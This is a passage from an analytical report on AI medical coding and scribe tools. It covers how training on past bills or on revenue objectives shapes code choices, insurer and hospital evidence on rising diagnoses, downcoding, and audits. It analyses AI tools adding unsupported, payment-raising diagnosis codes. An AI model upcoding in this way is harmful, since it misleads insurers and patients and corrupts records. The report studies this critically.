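
G > (1 − p) × a × C

where G is the extra payment, p is the probability that the chart supports the code, a is the audit rate and C is the cost of getting caught. With these numbers, the tool would add the code even if the chart certainly didn't support it, because the expected penalty would still be only $200. The insurer would have to audit more than 71% of such claims before the rule left out Erin's code.

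Imitation and revenue lead to the same bill for Erin, but they come apart for other patients:

| | Chart supports the code | Past coders billed it | Effect on payment | Follow the chart | Imitate past bills | Maximize revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin's borderline anemia | 30% | 60% | +$2,000 | Omit | Add | Add |
| Clear anemia that coders often overlook | 90% | 20% | +$2,000 | Add | Omit | Add |
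| Catheter infection that carries a penalty | 90% | 40% | −$1,000 | Add | Omit | Omit |

A model that chooses codes to increase revenue would correctly code the overlooked anemia, which a model that imitates human coders would miss. So if a hospital earns more after installing a coding tool, its bills may have become more accurate or less accurate.

Imitation can also exaggerate the habits it copies. A model that has only had supervised training would add the code for about 60% of patients like Erin, as the coders did. Now suppose reinforcement learning gives it 2 points for each match with the bill. If q is the probability that the model adds the code, its average score is

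2 × [0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)] = 0.8 + 0.4q

If coders bill a diagnosis for 60% of patients with similar records, a model trained to match the coders as often as possible does best by adding the code for every such patient. If they bill it for only 40%, the model does best by never adding it.

In one set of DRG-Sapphire experiments, reinforcement learning raised the share of single answers that matched the bill from 46.5% to 54.6%, but the share of cases in which at least one of eight answers matched fell from 76.2% to 60.6%. The model gave its most likely answer more often and offered fewer alternatives. This suits a tool that has to produce one bill, although the experiments did not test whether the favored DRGs paid more.

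### Diagnosis codes and the codes a model misses

In most research on automated coding, models predict the individual codes on a bill, and a grouper can then work out the DRG. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, trained small Qwen models to predict these codes on the MIMIC collections. They say supervised training taught the models an "empirical code prior", meaning how often each code occurs in the training bills. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's codes that are on the bill) and recall (the share of the bill's codes that the model predicts).

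On MIMIC-IV's full set of codes, the larger of the two models had an F1 of 52.0% after supervised training and 58.6% after reinforcement learning. PLM-ICD, an older model that scores every possible code separately, reached 59.6%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce missed codes. During further training, they listed in the prompt some of the billed codes that the model had left out. The prompt described these codes as confirmed to apply, based on the bill, and told the model to include them. If a coder had billed anemia for Dee, whose mild drop in hemoglobin nobody treated, a model that correctly left it out could get a hint to include it. The prompt gave no matching hints about codes to drop, though the reward still penalized extra codes. The effect was small. Recall rose from 54.2% to 55.0%, and precision fell from 63.7% to 63.0%.

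A model that imitates past bills might also add high-paying codes that the coders did not bill. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* (Chen, Hsu and Chen, 2026) looked for this in six models trained on MIMIC-IV codes, using 19,827 later admissions. PLM-ICD, again the most accurate, missed about 138,000 codes that coders had billed and added about 103,000 that they had not, so it proposed fewer codes overall than the coders did.

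The researchers ranked codes by the average DRG weight of the admissions in which they appear. About 80,000 of PLM-ICD's extra codes were related to something on the patient's bill. These were spread almost evenly over the ranking, with 24.3% in the lowest-paid quarter and 25.9% in the highest. This is some evidence that training a model to imitate coders doesn't add a strong bias toward higher-paying codes beyond any the coders already had.

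It is weak evidence, though, because a code can be common in expensive admissions without making them expensive. Chen, Hsu and Chen showed this by deleting individual codes from bills and rerunning the grouper. For 14 of the 20 codes they tried, the DRG never changed. These included pneumonia caused by a ventilator, which ranks very high on their measure. Deleting D62, the anemia code from the maternity ward, changed the DRG in 8.6% of 1,565 admissions. A model could overuse codes like D62, which sometimes decide the payment, and still look neutral on this measure. Past bills also determined which codes counted as extra, so a payment-driven code that the coders had billed would count as correct.

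### When the answer does not come from the bill

Other developers have taken their correct answers from other sources. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Oracle's ProFees, which picks the visit level for outpatient appointments. ProFees runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, which Oracle prompted but did not fine-tune.

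ProFees first identifies the type of visit described in the note. It then rates the three elements that determine how complex the doctor's decisions were: the problems addressed, the data reviewed, and the risk of the treatment. A second prompt has the model check each rating against a list of common errors. ProFees runs the whole process three times and keeps the majority rating. Fixed rules then turn the ratings into a code, with a visit qualifying for a level if at least two of the three elements reach it.

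Oracle had records of real visits, each with a billing code that a doctor chose and a professional coder then confirmed or changed. It had an in-house expert reread the notes and assign new codes rather than treat the billed codes as correct. On 117 visits used for development, this expert disagreed with the billed code 56% of the time, so a model trained on the billed codes would have learned answers that the expert mostly rejected. But the expert is one person at the company selling the tool, and the disagreement rate doesn't show whether the billed codes were too high or too low.

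The same expert assigned the correct codes for the 99 test visits. ProFees was almost 37 percentage points more accurate than a commercial rule-based system and about 5 points more accurate than the best single prompt. Nassar and colleagues report only these gains, not the accuracy itself. They counted only exact matches as correct, so billing a level too high counted the same as billing a level too low.

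Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, generated their training examples instead of using real bills, to avoid exposing patients' records. They work at Veradigm, a health data company, and Snowflake, a data platform company. To make an example for diagnosis codes, they picked a code at random and added others that plausibly occur with it. A language model then wrote a clinical note to fit those codes, imitating the structure and style of a real document but not its content. They then went through the finished note line by line, looked up candidate codes, had a language model choose among them, and treated its choices as the correct answers.

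Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on these notes raised its F1 for exact diagnosis codes from 0.18 to 0.70. The test used synthetic notes the model had not seen.

Clinical experts then reviewed 100 of the synthetic charts and accepted or rejected each code that the labeling process had assigned. The model's F1 against the accepted codes was only 0.44, with recall of 0.86 and precision of 0.32, so about two-thirds of the codes it proposed were not among the accepted ones. Some of those may have been correct, because the experts reviewed only codes already assigned, and a valid code that the labeling process had missed would count as an error. These charts also covered only advanced illness, frailty and social circumstances.

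Picking codes at random should weaken the link between how often a code appears and how well it pays. But because every note starts from codes that are supposed to apply, the model may see few notes like Dee's, in which the right wording is present but the illness is doubtful. Cook and colleagues did not report whether the surplus codes would have raised payment, so the low precision shows a tendency to add codes but is not evidence of a payment objective. They suggest that recall may matter at least as much as precision in professional coding, partly because missed procedure codes can cost money. A developer who tunes a model on that view would accept more false codes for a financial reason.

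Yuan and colleagues, who worked with Amazon, did the most to separate the correct answers from billing. Two experts coded each of 207 outpatient notes, and disagreements went to arbitration. PLM-ICD, which scores close to 60% on the Boston hospital's own codes, had an F1 of 24.8% on these notes. Most of that drop may come from the change of setting, since outpatient notes are shorter and describe different problems. We therefore can't use the drop to measure how far the Boston bills differ from expert judgment.

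### The newborn study and its 18% gain

Higher revenue is sometimes the main selling point of these models. In *Large Language Models Improve Coding Accuracy and Reimbursement* (2025), Holmes, Massarelli and colleagues studied 100 babies in one hospital's neonatal intensive care unit, none of whom needed help with breathing. They gave two OpenAI models all the doctors' notes from each stay and asked for diagnoses from a standard list. Two neonatologists independently judged the answers from both models and from the hospital's human coders, without knowing the source of each diagnosis.

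The better model, o3-mini, was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the human coders and 58.6% for GPT-4o. The difference between o3-mini and the human coders could easily be due to chance. Extrapolating to a full year, the study projects that o3-mini's correct diagnoses would bring in $5.71 million, 18% more than the $4.82 million from the human coders' work.

A model can be about as accurate as coders and still bring in more revenue if the two miss different things. Holmes and colleagues report that o3-mini found more of the severe diagnoses, and that doctors who did not know where the diagnoses came from agreed with them. This agreement is better evidence of legitimate fuller recording than a comparison with past bills could be. The model was also no less accurate on diagnoses that affected the DRG than on others, which is some evidence that it was not biased toward higher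 payment.

But the projection counts only the model's correct diagnoses. A hospital that used the tool without review would also bill for its mistakes, about a fifth of its answers, and some of those would raise the payment too. The actual increase could therefore be larger than 18%, with part of it unsupported. The sample is also small and comes from a single unit, in a specialty where a few severe diagnoses can change the payment a great deal. (Studies of what happens to spending after hospitals and clinics adopt such tools are a separate body of evidence.)

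All of these studies used models that are now well behind the best available, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current products. Even with stronger models, someone would still have to choose whose answers count as correct, and a stronger model trained to imitate past coders would copy them more faithfully.

### From matching bills to raising revenue

None of these developers rewarded a model for revenue. Chen, Hsu and Chen propose moving in that direction by building payment into the training loss, so that training gives more weight to codes associated with expensive admissions. Such a loss could resemble their scoring formula, which multiplies each error by a payment weight and counts a missed code twice as heavily as an extra one, on the grounds that a missed code loses money while an extra one only risks an audit.

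They used the formula to compare models and to choose which bills a human should check, and did not train on it. Suppose a developer did. Let P be the probability that past coders billed a code for a given chart, and W the payment weight. Leaving the code out has an expected cost of P × W, and adding it costs 0.5 × (1 − P) × W. Adding is cheaper whenever

P > 0.5 × (1 − P), which means P > 1/3

The model would add any code that coders had billed in more than a third of similar cases, whereas a rule that penalized missed and wrongly added codes equally would require more than half. The payment weight W cancels out for a single code, so the bias toward adding it comes entirely from penalizing the two errors differently. The payment weight would still make training put more emphasis on expensive codes than on cheap ones.

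A hospital or software company could also add a payment objective through the prompt, without any training. ProFees's published prompt template already mentions money, though in a balanced way. It describes the model's role as ensuring "compliance, accuracy, and proper reimbursement" and includes a warning that a wrong code can lead to rejected claims or audits. Nassar and colleagues tested the effects of removing the worked examples, the error check or the repeated runs, but not the effect of this wording.

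Researchers could test whether such instructions matter by giving a model the same charts twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a statement that the hospital needs to increase revenue, and counting how many codes or visit levels go up without support in the chart. None of the studies described here did this, and published tests of this kind appear to be rare or absent for billing codes. It is therefore unclear how readily a model that codes accurately under neutral instructions would code higher if an employer asked it to.

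## AI scribes and coding tools, and the records they leave behind

Hospitals and clinics already use AI scribes and coding tools on millions of visits, so researchers can compare bills from before and after adoption. Most of their evidence is about money, but it also matters to anyone who trains a model, because the notes and codes behind those bills stay in patients' records.

### Where each tool acts

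An AI scribe works during the visit and produces a draft note, which the clinician then reviews, edits and signs. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes this process in its account of Cleveland Clinic's rollout. A coding tool works on the chart after the visit. Wennberg and colleagues describe tools that search notes, lab results and lists of the patient's conditions for further diagnoses to bill.

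An AI scribe at Ruth's visit to her family doctor could record a blood count that the doctor mentioned aloud but might leave out of a note typed in a hurry. A coding tool could produce the prompt in Dee's hospital chart from her hemoglobin result alone, even if nobody had mentioned anemia.

Some AI scribes also suggest billing codes, according to *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a study by the health data company Trilliant Health. A coding tool may also read a note that a scribe drafted, so an exaggeration in the note can carry through to the bill.

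GAO cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. In another survey, every large health system that responded had adopted AI documentation tools, according to Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with hospitals, insurers and software companies. These findings are consistent because a health system can adopt a tool that only some of its clinicians use.

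### What doctors billed after getting a scribe

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) began offering its physicians one of two commercial scribes in August 2023. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied 1,565 UCSF physicians and about 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025, a period in which 698 of them gained access to a scribe.

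The researchers measured billing in relative value units (RVUs). Medicare gives each service a number of units, based on the clinician's work and the costs of running a practice, and pays a set amount per unit, about $32 in 2025. The researchers compared the change in each doctor's billing after getting a scribe with the change over the same weeks among doctors who had none. The two groups' billing had followed similar trends beforehand. Afterwards, compared with the other doctors, those with access to a scribe:

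- billed 0.04 more units per visit (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07)
- billed 1.81 more units per week (0.86 to 2.75)
- had 0.80 more visits per week (0.05 to 1.56)
- had about the same share of claims denied

At Medicare's rates, the weekly increase comes to $3,044 a year per physician.

Most of that money probably came from extra visits rather than higher billing per visit. The full sample of 1.9 million visits averages roughly ten per doctor per week, so 0.04 extra units per visit would add only about 0.4 units a week. A doctor with twenty visits a week would gain 0.8, which is still less than half of the 1.81. This calculation is rough because the researchers excluded some visits from the per-visit analysis and all the estimates have wide margins of error.

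The extra 0.04 units per visit could mean that doctors did more for each patient, that they coded the same care more fully, or that they upcoded. The study can't show which, since nobody compared the notes with what happened during the visit, and Holmgren and colleagues leave the question open. They also warn that doctors chose when to start, so early adopters may differ from others. The study counted doctors as adopters once a scribe was available, even for visits without it, so the effect on visits where they used one could be larger.

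The lack of extra denials is only weak evidence that the codes were right. An insurer can pay a claim without reading the note, and the study ended six months before Cigna began its automatic cuts to high visit levels.

Hospitals and software companies report much larger gains. HIT Consultant, a trade news site, reported that McLeod Health gained $1,004 per provider per month with a scribe called Suki, as level 3 visits fell and level 4 and 5 visits rose. That is about $12,000 a year, four times the UCSF figure. Wennberg and colleagues cite another company that advertises a gain of $13,000 per clinician. Hospitals may differ this much, but companies also have little reason to publicize customers whose revenue stayed flat.

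For training data, the number of diagnoses matters more than the fee. Dai and colleagues cite a Texas cancer practice where AI scribes raised the average number of documented diagnoses per visit from 3.0 to 4.1. At Riverside Health in Virginia, the number of diagnoses per visit that count toward a Medicare Advantage risk score rose by 14%, according to the scribe's maker. If a hospital's records changed that much, a model trained on notes from before and after the software arrived could treat the added diagnoses as an increase in disease.

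### Anemia after childbirth in Blue Cross claims

For hospital stays, the most detailed evidence comes from an interested party. Wennberg and colleagues analyzed claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for Blue Cross plans that cover about 62 million people. They separated hospitals where the share of maternity admissions with D62, the code for acute blood loss anemia, had grown by at least 30% from those where it hadn't:

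| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-growth hospitals: anemia coded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| High-growth hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia coded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The researchers picked the high-growth hospitals because their anemia coding had risen, so a large rise there is expected. The more informative result is that transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points while coded anemia rose by 8.3.

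These hospitals also started from a lower rate than the others. About half of the increase brought them level, and some of it could be legitimate, fuller recording of cases like Beth's, where the woman had anemia but the doctor never named it. The other half took them well past the other hospitals. Fuller recording can explain that half only if the other hospitals are still missing many cases.

Transfusion is a narrow measure of treatment, since women like Ruth can have anemia without needing a transfusion. RACmonitor points out that the official coding guidelines let a secondary diagnosis count if it required evaluation, treatment, tests, a longer stay or extra nursing care. Doctors generally save transfusions for severe cases, so a hospital that began to record mild anemia correctly would also report more anemia without giving more blood. The transfusion rates are good evidence that most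 of the added cases were mild, but they don't show that those cases were false.

In the RACmonitor article, a consultant who advises hospitals on documentation suggests that national safety measures on maternal bleeding may have made doctors more alert to it. We would expect such measures to raise coding at most hospitals, but coding barely changed outside the high-growth group. The consultant also concedes that some consulting companies have "pushed the boundaries" of what counts as this anemia.

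One Blue Cross plan audited charts from a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers, where coded anemia had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Working with its own obstetrician, the plan found that fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. This is much stronger evidence of upcoding than the transfusion rates, but it comes from one extreme system, and Wennberg and colleagues don't report the number of charts or the criteria. Some of the added codes may still have been correct. If the audited charts were typical, up to 4.7% of the system's maternity admissions had a valid anemia code, which could be more than the 2.9% that had any such code in 2022.

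Wennberg and colleagues did not measure AI use directly. They inferred it from the timing of the increase, surveys of hospitals, and press releases in which companies and health systems announced new software. They did not check whether the high-growth hospitals used these tools more than other hospitals did. A hospital could get the same result by hiring more documentation staff.

The cost estimates have a separate weakness because they count any real increase in illness as coding. Wennberg and colleagues calculated what hospital stays would have cost in 2024–2025 if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–2023 level, and they attribute the difference to coding. By their estimate, coding accounts for about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024. Crespin and colleagues studied an earlier period and found that changes in patients and hospitals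 explained nearly a third of the rise in top-severity stays.

*New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release for the analysis, reports that $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationally "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding.

### The $942 million estimate

In September 2026, the association published a second analysis of hospital stays. Its member insurers spent an estimated $942 million more over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, because hospitals billed for more complex care (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, Reuters). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. The new total can't be compared directly with the earlier $2.3 billion, which was a national estimate and included outpatient care.

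The second analysis also covers major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% among these patients, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33%. The association also says that anemia diagnoses increased without a rise in transfusions. It argues that a single lab value can be enough to suggest some secondary diagnoses, which makes them easy for software to find. This explanation fits excess acid well but blockages less well, since doctors usually diagnose a blockage from symptoms and scans.

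Luke Chalker, the association's data science chief, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools seem to be "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the dispute, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Headlines, however, attributed the whole $942 million to AI. The release names no hospitals or software companies and does not establish that any particular diagnosis was wrong.

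In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, asks why one hospital would diverge from a similar one that treats similar patients. Hashmi grants that "there may be an element of correct coding" but considers upcoding with the help of technology more likely. The comparison makes sicker patients an unlikely cause, but it doesn't distinguish upcoding from fuller recording, because hospitals can differ in how much they used to leave out.

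### Sicker patients, better notes or upcoding

Hospitals mainly argue that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published the month before the $942 million estimate, points to an aging population, more chronic disease, and simpler care moving out of hospitals. It also cites changes in coding guidelines and argues that AI tools make coding more accurate.

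As evidence, the association reports that hospitals' case-mix index, which it treats as a gauge of patients' illness, was about 5% higher in 2024 than in 2019. The index is the average payment weight of a hospital's admissions, and those weights depend on the diagnoses that the hospital records. If a hospital added D62 to every delivery, its index would rise even though the women were no sicker. A rise in the index could therefore reflect sicker patients, changes in coding, or both.

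Aging is also a poor explanation for the increase in anemia after childbirth, and few births have moved out of hospitals. The association's argument is more plausible for the overall growth in complex admissions. In the Blue Cross data, complex admissions rose from 51.2% to 55.4% even outside the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth. An older or sicker population could account for part of that increase.

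Companies that sell coding tools offer another explanation, that their software corrects years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Trilliant Health reaches a similar conclusion about outpatient visits, based on a study of six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by about 12 to 20 points for new ones. Trilliant suggests that doctors used to bill too low because their notes were incomplete or they feared fraud charges, and that scribes now capture the work doctors do.

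That may be true, but the study can't test it. It has no comparison group of systems without scribes, the visit rules changed midway through the period, in 2021, and scribes became common only toward the end. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that high-level billing was already rising in doctors' offices generally between 2018 and 2023.

The figures for 2021 to 2024 are more useful because they begin after the new rules took effect. Among established patients, high-level billing rose most, from 46.6% to 62.9%, for visits whose main code described a factor influencing health status, a category that includes checkups and follow-up care. It rose only from 33.1% to 35.0% for ear diseases. Either fuller notes or upcoding could explain this pattern more easily than sicker patients could.

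Trilliant considers fraud unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among software companies or among doctors at unrelated systems. Upcoding without fraud would need no conspiracy, since all six systems face similar payment rules and can buy similar software. Trilliant also argues that AI-based coding has to follow fixed rules, but those rules apply to the contents of a note that a language model has drafted.

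GAO says that AI tools could increase spending if they capture more diagnoses and services, but that the overall effect is uncertain and few independent studies have checked how accurate the tools are. One company told GAO that its coding software was more than 95% accurate at a five-hospital system. The meaning of that figure depends on who decided which codes were correct, as it does for the coding models trained on past bills.

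The Peterson Health Technology Institute concludes that AI tools are raising medical spending, and it notes that fuller coding would do so even if every code were correct. Caroline Pearson, the institute's director, said that hospitals, insurers and investors all privately concede that AI scribes increase coding intensity, according to Advisory Board (2026).

Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University quoted by Bot Mutiny, thinks that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate but that some "don't influence the patient's care". Even if such a diagnosis is true, it could be a problem in training data because a model could learn to expect no treatment after it. Diagnoses that appear only in health risk assessments could cause a similar problem.

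### Insurers' downcoding and the contest between tools

An insurer that doubts a bill can ask for the note and have someone read it, but this is slow. Many insurers instead use software to downcode, which means paying for a lower visit level than the doctor billed. Advisory Board reports that the software flags doctors who bill levels 4 and 5 unusually often, and that insurers then pay for some of those visits one level lower, about $50 less on average.

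That is a lot compared with the gain at UCSF, where the extra 0.04 units per visit were worth about $1.30 at Medicare's rates. An insurer that cut the payment for one visit in 40 by $50 would take back almost all of the gain.

Hospitals object that automatic cuts also affect correct bills. The American Hospital Association says insurers often reduce payment without looking at the medical record, then reverse the decision on appeal after the hospital has spent money contesting the cut. It also accuses insurers of inconsistency, since some of them describe their members as sicker when their own payments depend on it. Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial at Blue Cross companies, but lowering a visit by one billing level may not count as a clinical denial.

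Insurers can also respond by lowering their rates for all clinics. Suppose two clinics each see 100 equally sick patients, and the insurer pays $90 for a level 3 visit and $130 for a level 4. Each clinic bills half its visits at each level and earns $11,000. The first clinic then buys an AI scribe and bills 60 visits at level 4, which raises its income to $11,400. The insurer cuts all fees by about 1.8% to bring its total spending back to $22,000. The first clinic now earns about $11,196 and the second about $10,804.

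The second clinic has lost almost $200 without changing anything. It now has a reason to buy a scribe too, even if its doctors were happy with their notes. HIT Consultant reports a similar concern that downcoding may disproportionately harm small and rural providers that haven't adopted AI.

The insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital company HCA expects to save about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, though these totals cover more than billing. Actuaries at 27 health plans forecast that AI-enabled revenue tools will be the leading cause of cost growth in 2027, AJMC (2026) reports, but insurers also negotiate prices with hospitals. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term but save money later, according to *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering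 them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026).

The contest may be further along in prior authorization, where a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. Participants in the Peterson institute's workshop described "bot wars", in which the two sides' software exchanges more and more messages about the same request. The institute warns that billing could follow the same course. It is conjecture, but hospitals' tools could then learn which wording gets past insurers' tools, and the notes would reflect that wording as well as the patient's condition.

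Downcoding could also affect training data more directly. If a doctor bills a visit at level 4 and the insurer pays for level 3, the visit may have one label in the hospital's records and another in the insurer's payment data. Because insurers target doctors who bill high levels unusually often, the label in the payment data would depend on the doctor as well as the visit.

### How today's notes could become training data

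AI tools could influence their own successors if developers train new models on the records they helped write. That would take four steps, and the evidence is much better for the first two:

1. Software drafts notes and proposes codes, and clinicians approve them. This happens on a large scale. At one health system, more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million visits within 14 months, according to *Beyond human ears*.
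2. The resulting records differ from what clinicians would have written alone. The UCSF study found slightly higher billing per visit, and some hospitals report many more diagnoses. The Blue Cross figures are consistent with this but don't identify which hospitals used AI.
3. Developers train models on those records. They have trained on earlier notes and bills for years, so this would be easy to do. But much of the data behind the published models, including MIMIC-III and the notes used for NYUTron, is older than today's scribes. Dai and colleagues expect successful scribe companies to profit from the data they accumulate, but they do not follow any of that data into a training set.
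4. The new models repeat the earlier tools' habits and strengthen them. This is conjecture, though simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

Suppose doctors write "acute blood loss anemia" for 30% of women with a mild drop in hemoglobin like Dee's. A developer trains a scribe on their notes, and the scribe drafts the phrase for 30% of similar women. Doctors keep it 95% of the time. Because they now rely on the draft, they add the phrase to only 10% of the notes that lack it. The new share is

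0.95 × 30% + 0.10 × 70% = 35.5%

If the developer retrains the scribe on the new notes, the share rises to about 40%, and after five rounds it passes 50%. More generally, if r is the current share, a is the fraction of drafted phrases that doctors keep, and b is the fraction of other notes to which they add the phrase, then

next share = a·r + b·(1 − r)

The share settles at b / (1 − a + b), which is 67% with these numbers, even though the women are no more anemic than before and nobody has rewarded the scribe for raising revenue.

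The result depends heavily on how carefully doctors review the drafts. If they kept the phrase only 70% of the time, its share would fall and settle at 25%. The records would change more abruptly if the tool always gave the most common answer, which reinforcement learning can encourage. Once the phrase passed 50%, doctors who kept 95% of the tool's drafts would leave it in 95% of the charts. Dai and colleagues recommend that health systems turn off automatic acceptance and require clinicians to actively review diagnoses and billing entries.

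Doctors' edits could also push an AI scribe's wording toward the language that payment requires. In *An Evaluation of AI-Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a study of clinicians' discussions about AI scribes, many clinicians valued the tools partly for capturing that language, including wording for hierarchical condition categories (HCCs). If a company trained its scribe on users' edits or ratings, the training could reward this wording even if the company never set a payment objective.

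Training on such notes could also improve models. A scribe might record Beth's dizziness and prompt her doctor to name the anemia, so a later model's training data would include one fewer sick woman without a diagnosis. For that to help, developers would need to know which notes a scribe had drafted. At UCSF, doctors with access to a scribe accounted for only 15% of the visits that Holmgren and colleagues analyzed individually, so the hospital's records mix notes written with and without scribes. Two patients with the same illness could have different diagnoses on record because only one of their doctors used a scribe.

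GAO reports that some AI scribes may not store recordings or transcripts of the original conversation. Without them, a developer who finds "dizzy when standing" in a signed note can't tell whether the patient said it or the software added it.

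## Detecting payment-driven distortion in health records

A health record rarely shows why someone added a diagnosis. To find codes that someone may have added because of payment, auditors and researchers compare the codes in a record with other evidence, such as the rest of the chart, the patient's lab results and treatment, or the records of similar people under another payment system. Each comparison depends on an assumption about what an undistorted record would look like.

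### Medicare's audits of insurers' diagnoses

CMS checks the diagnoses that Medicare Advantage insurers submit through a program called Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV). Analysis Group (2026), an economics consultancy, describes it as a sampling method for making sure that patients' records support the codes. Auditors pick some of a plan's members, obtain their medical records and check whether the records support each diagnosis that raised the payment. They can then work out what CMS should have paid for those members.

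Suppose auditors sample 200 of a plan's 50,000 members and find an average overpayment of $300, which would be $15 million across the whole plan. If overpayments vary between members with a standard deviation of $1,500, the standard error of the average is $1,500 / √200 ≈ $106. A cautious auditor who used the lower end of a 90% confidence interval would claim only about $126 per member, or $6.3 million. The audit therefore gives a rough total for the plan, but it checks individual codes for only 200 members.

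In 2025, a federal court ruled against the rule allowing CMS to apply a sample's error rate to the whole plan. The ruling mattered because much more money is at stake if CMS can do this. The law firm Proskauer says CMS is working through a backlog of audits while defending its approach against legal challenges.

On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed further changes to Medicare Advantage audits. It estimates that they could recover an average of about $9 billion in overpayments per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment on the proposal until January 19, 2027.

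The changes are part of a wider anti-fraud rule that would also require Medicare Advantage plans to report providers they suspect of fraud. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, reports that CMS expects the whole rule to save $90 billion over ten years. Audit collections of $9 billion a year would add up to the same total, so either the audits account for nearly all the projected savings or CMS calculated the two figures on different bases.

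The health department's inspector general runs separate audits, and in September 2026 it released findings on two plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that both had frequently exaggerated their members' health needs and that the overpayments came to almost $180 million over two years. We can't infer from two plans how common unsupported codes are across Medicare Advantage, especially if the auditors chose plans or diagnoses where they expected errors.

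### When the chart supports a doubtful code

An auditor who checks only whether the chart supports a code would accept the anemia code on Dee's chart. Her doctor wrote "acute blood loss anemia", which is what the code requires, although her hemoglobin had barely dropped and nobody treated her for it. To question the code, a reviewer has to compare the diagnosis with clinical criteria, such as how far her hemoglobin fell and whether she had symptoms. The Blue Cross plan that audited a hospital system with unusually high anemia coding made this comparison and found that fewer than a fifth of the cases met its criteria.

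Whether a diagnosis code passes review can depend on the reviewer's criteria. Suppose a reviewer requires a hemoglobin below 10 and some treatment. Ruth and Carol meet both criteria. Erin's hemoglobin was 9.9, but she fails because her doctor ordered only another blood count. The official coding guidelines let a secondary diagnosis count if it led to further tests, so Erin's hospital could defend the code even if her insurer rejected it under its own criteria. Reviewers can also disagree when they apply the same criteria to the same note.

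Payment audits generally start from the codes on the bill, so they would miss a patient who had anemia but no code for it. To measure under-recording, reviewers would also have to read charts that lack the code, and an insurer has little reason to pay for that. Payment audits also can't catch an error that is already in the chart, such as a symptom that an AI scribe added by mistake.

### Checking codes against tests and treatment

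Chart review is slow, so researchers often use a discordance test instead, which can run on millions of records. They decide which lab values, prescriptions or procedures a real case should have in the record, then count the patients who have the diagnosis code but lack that evidence.

On Ruth's ward, the four women with the anemia code would come out very differently depending on the evidence the analyst expected:

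| Evidence expected | Ruth and Carol | Erin | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transfusion | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Iron treatment | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Iron treatment or a repeat blood count | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Hemoglobin below 11 | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Let Δc be the increase in the share of admissions with the code, and Δt the increase in the share with the expected treatment. If doctors would give that treatment to a fraction k of the genuine cases among the added codes, then

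genuine share of the added codes ≈ Δt / (k × Δc)

At the Blue Cross high-growth hospitals, coded anemia rose by 8.3 percentage points and transfusions by 0.4. In 2022, these hospitals had given about one transfusion for every five women with the code. If k, the share of genuine added cases that get a transfusion, is still 20%, then only 0.4 / (0.20 × 8.3) ≈ 24% of the added codes are genuine. But if the hospitals had begun to record milder anemia, doctors might transfuse only 5% of the genuine added cases, and about 96% of the added codes would be genuine. We can't determine k from the claims data, so somebody would have to read a sample of the charts.

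Lab values depend less on a doctor's decision to treat, but they exist only if someone ordered the test. UK Biobank avoided this problem by testing every volunteer. In ordinary records, an analyst who mistakes a missing result for a normal one will flag patients whom nobody tested. A normal result can also mislead if the patient's treatment is working.

Prescriptions are useful for checking diagnoses because a pharmacy's claim usually shows that the patient collected the drug. Meyers and colleagues used prescriptions to check the rising risk scores of patients whose doctors had joined corporate practices. However, one drug may treat several illnesses, and a mild illness may need no drug.

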